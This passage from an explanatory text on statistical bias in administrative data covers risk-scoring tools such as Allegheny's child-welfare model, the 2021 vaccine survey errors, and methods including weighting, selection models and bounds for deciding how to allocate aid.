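Having more records can also make people look needier or more dangerous. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to score a family from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years. Staff then decide whether to investigate.

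Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that such a tool wrongly treats poverty as a sign of danger. A parent who gets treatment for addiction at a public clinic leaves a county record, while one who pays a private therapist does not. The label may be skewed too. If officials discover a larger share of the serious cases among families who use public services than among others, a model will learn that those families are more dangerous. The aid office's records made East look needier than West in the same way, but here a high score brings an investigation instead of aid.

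The tool's defenders point out that staff could already look up many of these records, but did so inconsistently. Evidence from outside the child-welfare system also supports their case. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, found in 2020 that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 evaluation for the county found that the gap in case-opening rates between Black and White children narrowed after the tool was introduced.

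The hospital evidence makes it unlikely that the scores reflect only surveillance, but it does not show that equally dangerous households get equal scores. To test that, researchers would need to make a comparison like the one Obermeyer and colleagues made for illness, comparing injury rates between children with the same score whose families do and do not use public services. If the scores exaggerate the risk in families with many records, children in those families should have fewer injuries than other children with the same score.

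### Accuracy under severe scarcity

Better records and labels would make rankings more accurate. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that when places are very scarce, greater accuracy can widen the relative gap between groups. In their model, the level of need or risk, Z, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, but the average is higher in group A than in group B by Δ. The algorithm produces a score

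Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the score's accuracy. Everyone with a score above t gets a place. The disparity D is group A's chance of a place divided by group B's.

For a high cut-off, D is close to the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at t. If the group averages are μ_A and μ_B, that ratio is

exp(−½[(t − ρμ_A)² − (t − ρμ_B)²]) = exp(tρΔ − ½ρ²[μ_A² − μ_B²])

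The last term does not depend on t, so D grows in proportion to exp(tρΔ). With Δ = 0.5, raising the cut-off by 1 multiplies D by about 1.65 if ρ is 1, and by 1.28 if ρ is 0.5. For two groups of equal size, the exact values are:

| Share of people who get a place | D with ρ = 0.5 | D with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Scarcity and accuracy thus reinforce each other. The growth is exponential in the cut-off, but the cut-off rises slowly as places become scarcer. Reducing places from 5 to 1 per cent of people raises the cut-off by only 0.7.

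The argument concerns differences in Z itself, not measurement error, because Moon and colleagues define Δ as the gap that remains after developers have removed bias from the data. Two people with the same Z have the same chance of a place, whatever their group. If Z is real need, a more accurate score gives places to needier people, including the neediest members of group B. With places for 5 per cent of people, a score with ρ = 0.5 selects only about a quarter of the neediest 5 per cent, while a perfect score selects them all.

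In one of the paper's tests, a model ranked US breast cancer patients by their risk of dying within five years. When the top 5 per cent got a place, Black patients were 1.96 times as likely as White patients to get one. They were also 1.96 times as likely to die of the disease within five years, so the disparity in places matched the difference in need.

The gap is harder to interpret in the other test, which used 37,201 case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child-welfare agency. A language model judged whether each note recorded progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. Families in inner Toronto had an average risk of 0.44, compared with 0.39 further out. Some of that difference could come from how staff in the two areas write notes. If a system ranks people by a flawed proxy for need, such as documented progress or medical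 spending, ranking them more accurately by that proxy can amplify the flaw along with any real difference.

Moon and colleagues expect the disparity to be worse when one group's records are less reliable, but their simulation does not show that this holds in general. In their formula, a lower ρ moves a group's average score towards zero. This lowers group B's average in the simulation, where it is above zero, but would raise it if it were below zero.

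They suggest that agencies report D for a range of budgets, and consider increasing supply or holding lotteries among people with similar scores. If the scores are accurate, a lottery excludes some people with greater need. Suppose an agency has places for 5 per cent of people and fills them at random from the 10 per cent with the highest scores. With ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, D falls from 2.9 to 2.4, but half of the neediest 5 per cent miss out.

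## Weighting, selection models and bounds

Most of the corrections in the case studies suit one kind of record, such as duplicate reports of a fallen tree or a second count after a census. Statisticians also have general methods for incomplete data, which an agency could apply to a household survey or a patient register. These methods are hard to check because the true values are rarely known. In 2021, however, large surveys asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine while the government was separately counting doses.

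### The vaccination surveys of 2021

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys weighted their answers.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | Characteristics used for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
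| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | Age, gender, state |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some waves, party |

The CDC's count also has errors, but if it were off by 5 per cent, the largest survey would still have been 14 to 20 percentage points too high.

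Delphi–Facebook recruited people through Facebook news feeds and did not weight for education or race. Even after weighting, adults without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points, and Black and Asian adults by about half. These groups reported lower vaccination rates, which explains part of the error. But Household Pulse weighted for both education and race and did little better. It could invite only about 81 per cent of households, those for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number. Political views may also have mattered, since they are related to both vaccination and survey response.

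Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave internet access to members who had none. Its weights varied little, which suggests its accuracy came mainly from how it recruited people rather than from later adjustment.

A government sending mobile clinics to the least vaccinated states needs an accurate ranking of states more than an accurate national average. In March, the two large surveys ranked states very differently from the CDC (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26). By May, the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the surveys' errors in the national average had grown. As with shrinkage, an error that affects every place about equally changes the ranking little.

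Similar errors occurred elsewhere. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and finds a median error of 9.8 points, usually an overestimate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* finds that a Facebook-based survey in India, with about 25,000 responses at a time, was off by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of its size was off by 14.

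### How a small defect outweighs a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a formula that explains why size helped so little. Let a population have N people, let Y be the quantity of interest, and let R = 1 for the n people whose value is recorded. The share recorded is f = n/N. The average among recorded people is the population average of R × Y divided by f, so

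sample average − true average = [average of RY − f × average of Y] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √[f(1 − f)]. If σ is the standard deviation of Y, this gives

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be recorded. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample in which the recorded answers are accurate.

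A simple random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error of the biased sample gives the effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would do equally well:

m = f / [(1 − f)ρ²] = σ² / error²

By the end of May 2021, Delphi–Facebook put vaccine uptake at 70 per cent and the CDC put it at 53 per cent, according to Harvard (2021). With 250,000 responses from about 255 million adults, f is 0.00098 and √[(1 − f)/f] is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer with a true rate of 53 per cent is √(0.53 × 0.47), or 0.50. The data defect correlation is therefore 0.17 / (32 × 0.50), or about 0.011, and the effective sample size is 0.25 / 0.17², or about 9. (The published estimate was weighted, so this is the defect that remained after weighting.)

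Even a correlation as small as 0.011 is far larger than random sampling would typically have produced, which is around 1/√N, or 0.00006. If the correlation stayed the same, a million responses a week would still have left an error of 8.5 points and an effective sample size of about 34.

Administrative records can have the same problem even when they cover much of a population. If a register includes half of all households and ρ is 0.05, its effective sample size is 400. An agency that wanted only the average might do as well with a random survey of 400 households. The register could still be more useful for deciding whom to pay, because a small survey leaves out most households.

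The data defect can sometimes be estimated from past errors. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollster had chosen respondents to resemble the adult population, but for estimating Donald Trump's vote share, state samples of 85 to 4,222 people had effective sizes of only 12 to 22. Subtracting the error implied by the average defect in 2016 reduced the typical state error from 13 to 5 points. An agency could make the same correction if a full count showed how far off its routine data had been and the defect stayed roughly constant, though Chooi warns that it may not.

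### Weighting and post-stratification

Inverse-probability weighting estimates each household's chance of being recorded, π(x), from its observed characteristics x. It then counts each recorded household 1/π(x) times:

estimated average = Σ [yᵢ / π(xᵢ)] / Σ [1 / π(xᵢ)]

A household with a 25 per cent chance stands for four households, itself and three that nobody recorded. Post-stratification reaches the same goal by sorting people into groups of known size. If group j has N_j people and a recorded average of ȳ_j, then

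estimated average = Σ N_j ȳ_j / Σ N_j

Both methods assume that data are missing at random given x, and both need some data from every group. In Middle Juba, where nobody was interviewed, π is zero and the weight 1/π is undefined. A very small π is nearly as bad, because a single household with π = 0.002 would represent 500 households.

Doubly robust methods add a model that predicts y from x and use the weights to correct its average error. The estimate is right in large samples if either the weights or the prediction model is right. But both rely on the same x, so these methods offer no protection when recording depends on need itself.

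Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested weighting by treating the census survey records of 1.48 million Californians as a complete population, so they could compare estimates of public health coverage in 281 areas with the true values. They drew a small random sample of about 7,300 people and a large biased one of about 74,000. Selection into the large sample depended mainly on income, but the methods could adjust only for age, race and sex. The table gives the typical error for an area in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error), with a column for each of three levels of bias in the large sample's overall average.

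| Method | 3-point bias | 6-point bias | 19-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, each area separately | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Random sample, areas combined in a model | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Both samples, weighted by age, race and sex | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Biased sample alone, post-stratified | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, biased one discounted if they disagree | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
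| Both samples, weights that also use the outcome | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Adding the large sample helped when the bias was mild, even though the weights ignored income. When the bias was severe, the weighted estimates were much worse than those from the random sample alone, and the 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true value.

An agency usually doesn't know how biased its large sample is. The fifth method is a cautious choice in that case, because it gives the large sample less influence the more the two samples differ. The last method was the most accurate throughout, but it requires a random sample that also records the outcome, so that the analyst can see whether people with health coverage are too common or too rare in the large sample. The outcome then becomes one of the observed characteristics. A small, good survey can therefore make a large, biased dataset usable, but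 the analyst cannot correct the bias using the large dataset alone.

### Borrowing strength from similar places

The random sample had only about 26 respondents per area, too few for a reliable estimate of each area on its own. Small-area estimation, which uses a model to combine data from areas with similar characteristics, cut the sample's error from 13.5 to 5.7 points without any new interviews.

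The best-known version is the model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979. It starts from each area's survey average, y, which has a sampling variance D. A regression across all areas predicts what the average should be from characteristics such as tax records or night lights. If A is the variance of true differences between areas that the regression does not explain, the final estimate is

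γ × survey average + (1 − γ) × regression prediction, where γ = A / (A + D)

This is the shrinkage formula from the earlier sections, except that estimates move towards a prediction for similar places instead of the overall mean.

Suppose a survey finds 60 per cent poverty in a district where the regression predicts 35 per cent. The survey figure has a standard error of 12 points, and districts typically differ from their predictions by 6 points. The survey figure then gets a weight of γ = 36 / (36 + 144) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 35 = 40 per cent. This is sensible if the high survey figure was mostly sampling error. But if a mine has just closed and true poverty is 60 per cent, the estimate misses a third of it. Four times as many interviews would raise γ to 0.5 and the estimate to 47.5 per cent. With no interviews, the estimate would be the predicted 35 per cent.

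The method therefore works best for typical places and worst for unusual ones. In the Californian test, the intervals from a related model contained the truth the intended 95 per cent of the time, but that is an average over 281 areas, and the intervals could still have failed in a few unusual ones. The method also assumes that each survey average is unbiased. If interviewers miss the poorest households everywhere, the regression is fitted to averages that make every area look better off than it is, and pooling them makes the estimates more precise without removing the bias.

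### Why the data cannot tell MAR from MNAR

Suppose a district has 100 households and an agency manages to survey 40 of them. It finds that 12 of the 40, or 30 per cent, are poor. Two very different explanations fit this result.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households in the district | 30 | 50 |
| Chance of recording a poor household | 40% | 24% |
| Chance of recording any other household | 40% | 56% |
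| Poor households recorded | 12 | 12 |
| Other households recorded | 28 | 28 |

No statistical test can distinguish between the two columns, because both imply identical data. In general, the poverty rate among households with characteristics X depends on three things: the share recorded, the poverty rate among those recorded, and the poverty rate among those not recorded. The data reveal only the first two. Missing at random (MAR) is the assumption that the two poverty rates are equal, but any other rate from 0 to 100 per cent among unrecorded households would fit the data equally well. Recording more characteristics may make MAR more plausible, but the poverty rate among unrecorded households remains unknown within each smaller group.

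Only information from outside a survey can settle the matter. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) linked a labour market survey to government records for the whole population. People who took part differed greatly from those who did not, and the paper reports that the differences persisted after adjustment for observed characteristics.

### A variable that affects recording but not need

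James Heckman's selection model, developed in the 1970s, is meant to correct for unobserved reasons why some households are missing from the data. It requires a variable that changes a household's chance of being recorded but has no other connection with its need. An agency could create one by randomly assigning villages to receive either one visit or several. If repeated visits reach more households and average recorded wealth is lower in those villages than in villages visited once, the harder-to-reach households must be poorer, and those never reached are probably poorer still.

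The model has two equations:

wealth: Y = β·X + ε

recording: R = 1 if a + u > 0, where a depends on X and on the number of visits

Here ε and u stand for unobserved influences on wealth and on recording. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution, with u having a standard deviation of 1. If κ is their covariance, the average wealth of recorded households is

E[Y | X, visits, R = 1] = β·X + κλ, where λ = φ(a) / Φ(a)

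φ is the height of the normal curve at a, and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the share of households recorded. The term κλ is the bias.

Suppose one visit reaches 40 per cent of households in one group of villages, and several visits reach 80 per cent in a second group. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is then 0.966 in the first group and 0.350 in the second. If average recorded wealth is 55.8 in the first group and 52.1 in the second, the coefficient on λ is κ = (55.8 − 52.1) / (0.966 − 0.350) = 6.0. True average wealth in both groups is 55.8 − 6.0 × 0.966 = 50.0, lower than either recorded average.

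This answer depends on the normal curve, which describes households that no visit reached, and the curve matters more when response is poor. If the two groups had response rates of 20 and 40 per cent and average wealth of 58.4 and 55.8, the formula would again give 50.0, but extending a straight line through the two points to full response would give 48.0.

Without the extra variable, a depends only on X. The bias term is then hard to distinguish from β·X, because λ is close to a straight line over much of its range. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's estimates can be poor here, and proposes a less restrictive model that does not need the variable if other assumptions hold. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) points out that a suitable variable is difficult to find. *Estimating Program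 Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) suggests using features of the interview, such as its date, length or mode. The date would be a bad choice for measuring hunger if interviews in remote villages took place in the months before the harvest.

Michigan provided a test of these corrections when it began requiring all students to take a college entrance exam in 2007, which raised participation from 64 to 99 per cent. Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, applied eight methods to the incomplete scores from earlier years and compared the results with the nearly complete later scores. For the extra variable, they used distance to the test centre and severe weather around exam dates. More flexible corrections usually did better than Heckman's, but none did better than an ordinary regression with no correction for selection.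 Heckman's model without an extra variable usually did worst.

The extra variables did predict who took the exam, so weak predictors do not explain the result. The assumption of normal distributions failed, and the correction term was almost a linear function of the other inputs. More detailed student data helped most methods more than changing the correction did. The comparison used a single dataset and covered differences between groups of students, not the overall average. It still suggests that an agency should not assume a selection model will improve its estimates.

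Randomised variables may work better. Some surveys randomly vary how much they offer people for taking part. Dutz and colleagues used such payments in a model that allows for two separate hidden influences on participation. Its estimates and ranges were narrower and closer to the truth than those of the other methods they tried.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which adapts selection models to machine learning, recommends them only when unobserved factors affect recording. If observed characteristics explain recording, weighting is simpler and gives the right answer in large samples. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) adds that selection models are most practical when people drop out of an existing study, because their characteristics are already on file. By the same reasoning, selection models would be hard to use for families missing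 from every household list.

The size of the correction can also vary within one survey. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, 2026) estimated the correlation between answering and opinion for several questions in a US election survey. The correlation was near zero for the death penalty and trust in the media, and 0.19 for unemployment. Across all the questions, it was about 0.5 at most. An agency that found little bias in a survey's figures on schooling could not assume the same for its figures on hunger.

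### A variable that tracks need but not recording

Shadow-variable methods require a variable that is known for every household and related to need. Among households with the same need, this variable must not affect which ones get recorded.

Suppose satellite images show that 55 per cent of all roofs in the district are thatched. Among the surveyed households, 80 per cent of the poor ones have thatched roofs and 30 per cent of the others. If interviewers reach poor households equally often whatever their roofs, and likewise for other households, these percentages also hold for households that nobody surveyed. The true poverty rate p must then satisfy

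0.80p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.55

so p is 50 per cent, as in the second account above.

Weighting the same data by roof type gives a different answer. Among surveyed households, 53 per cent of those with thatched roofs are poor, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. Thatched roofs make up 55 per cent of all roofs in the district, so the weighted poverty rate is 0.55 × 53 + 0.45 × 11, or about 34 per cent. Weighting assumes that poverty does not affect recording once roof type is known, while the shadow-variable method assumes that roof type does not affect recording once poverty is known. The data fit both assumptions equally well, so choosing between 34 and 50 per cent requires knowing how the interviewers worked.

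Interviewers might avoid remote villages, where even better-off households have thatched roofs. The surveyed percentages would then be too low. If the true figures were 85 and 40 per cent, poverty would be (55 − 40) / (85 − 40), or 33 per cent. A satellite wealth score has a similar drawback when used as a shadow variable. It is available for every place, but it partly reflects roads, which also affect where interviewers go.

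The variable must also be strongly related to need. If 80 per cent of poor households and 30 per cent of other households have thatched roofs, an error of one percentage point in the overall share of thatched roofs changes the estimated poverty rate by two points. If the figures are 50 and 45 per cent, the same error changes it by 20 points.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An agency that trusts none of these assumptions can still work out what the data rule out. If it surveys 40 per cent of households and 30 per cent of those are poor, then

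poverty rate = 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × q

where q is the unknown poverty rate among the other 60 per cent. If none of them are poor, the rate is 12 per cent. If all are, it is 72 per cent. The range is always as wide as the share of households not surveyed, and a larger district would not narrow it.

Such worst-case bounds can be uninformative. Chooi cites work by Dominitz and Manski on an election poll with a reported error of about 3 per cent. Allowing for the unknown views of people who had not answered raised the error to about 49 per cent. Even these bounds are valid only if the agency knows how many households exist. If the household list omits a quarter of them, the survey has reached only 30 per cent of all households, and the range widens to between 9 and 79 per cent.

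Each added assumption narrows the range. If the missed households are at least as likely to be poor as the surveyed ones, their poverty rate, q, is at least 30 per cent and the district's poverty rate lies between 30 and 72 per cent. If they are also at most twice as likely to be poor, q is at most 60 per cent and the upper limit for the district falls to 48 per cent. Readers who find the second assumption too strong can use the first range.

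Sensitivity analysis does this step by step. Let δ be the odds of poverty among missed households divided by the odds among surveyed ones, where odds are the number of poor households per non-poor household. Missing at random (MAR) means δ = 1.

| δ | Poverty among missed households | Poverty in the district |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 40% |
| 4 | 63% | 50% |

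Deciding which values are plausible is hard, but people who know the fieldwork can help. *Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025) simulates vaccination surveys that include whichever children are easiest to reach. A full baseline census supplies most of the inputs, and staff of the medical aid organisation ALIMA supplied six levels of hidden selection to test, from 1 to 1.5. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) deals with models instead of averages and develops an upper limit on the error that may go undetected in a biased sample.

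### Allocating on a range

Suppose an agency can help one of three districts of equal size and wants to choose the poorest. The last three columns apply the same δ to every district.

| District | Surveyed | Poor among surveyed | Worst-case range | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 36–46% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 12–72% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 15% | 12–32% | 15% | 17% | 20% |

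The agency can rule out C without any assumption about the missed households, since C's highest possible rate is below A's lowest. A is poorer than B if δ is below about 2.35, and B is poorer if δ is higher, so officials only need to agree on which side of 2.35 it probably lies. If δ may differ between the districts, they should compare the ranges instead.

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible mistake. If the agency picks A, the worst case is that A has 36 per cent poverty and B has 72, a shortfall of 36 points. If it picks B, the worst case is 46 per cent in A and 12 in B, a shortfall of 34. The rule therefore favours B, although B looks less poor in the survey. In effect, it ranks districts by the midpoints of their ranges, which assumes that half of all missed households are poor. A district with no survey would rank above one known to have 45 per cent poverty. In a country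 where poverty is rare, this places unsurveyed districts far too high, so the rule works better once the agency has narrowed the ranges.

A small follow-up may be better than either rule. If interviewers return to 100 randomly chosen missed households in a large district like B and find 70 of them poor, the district's poverty rate is 0.12 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 54 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. B is then poorer than A even if every missed household in A is poor. The follow-up has to reach nearly all the chosen households, as teams in Zambia tried to do when they returned to missed households. If it reaches only those that are easier to reach, the original problem remains on a smaller scale. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers a correction for nonrandom follow-ups.
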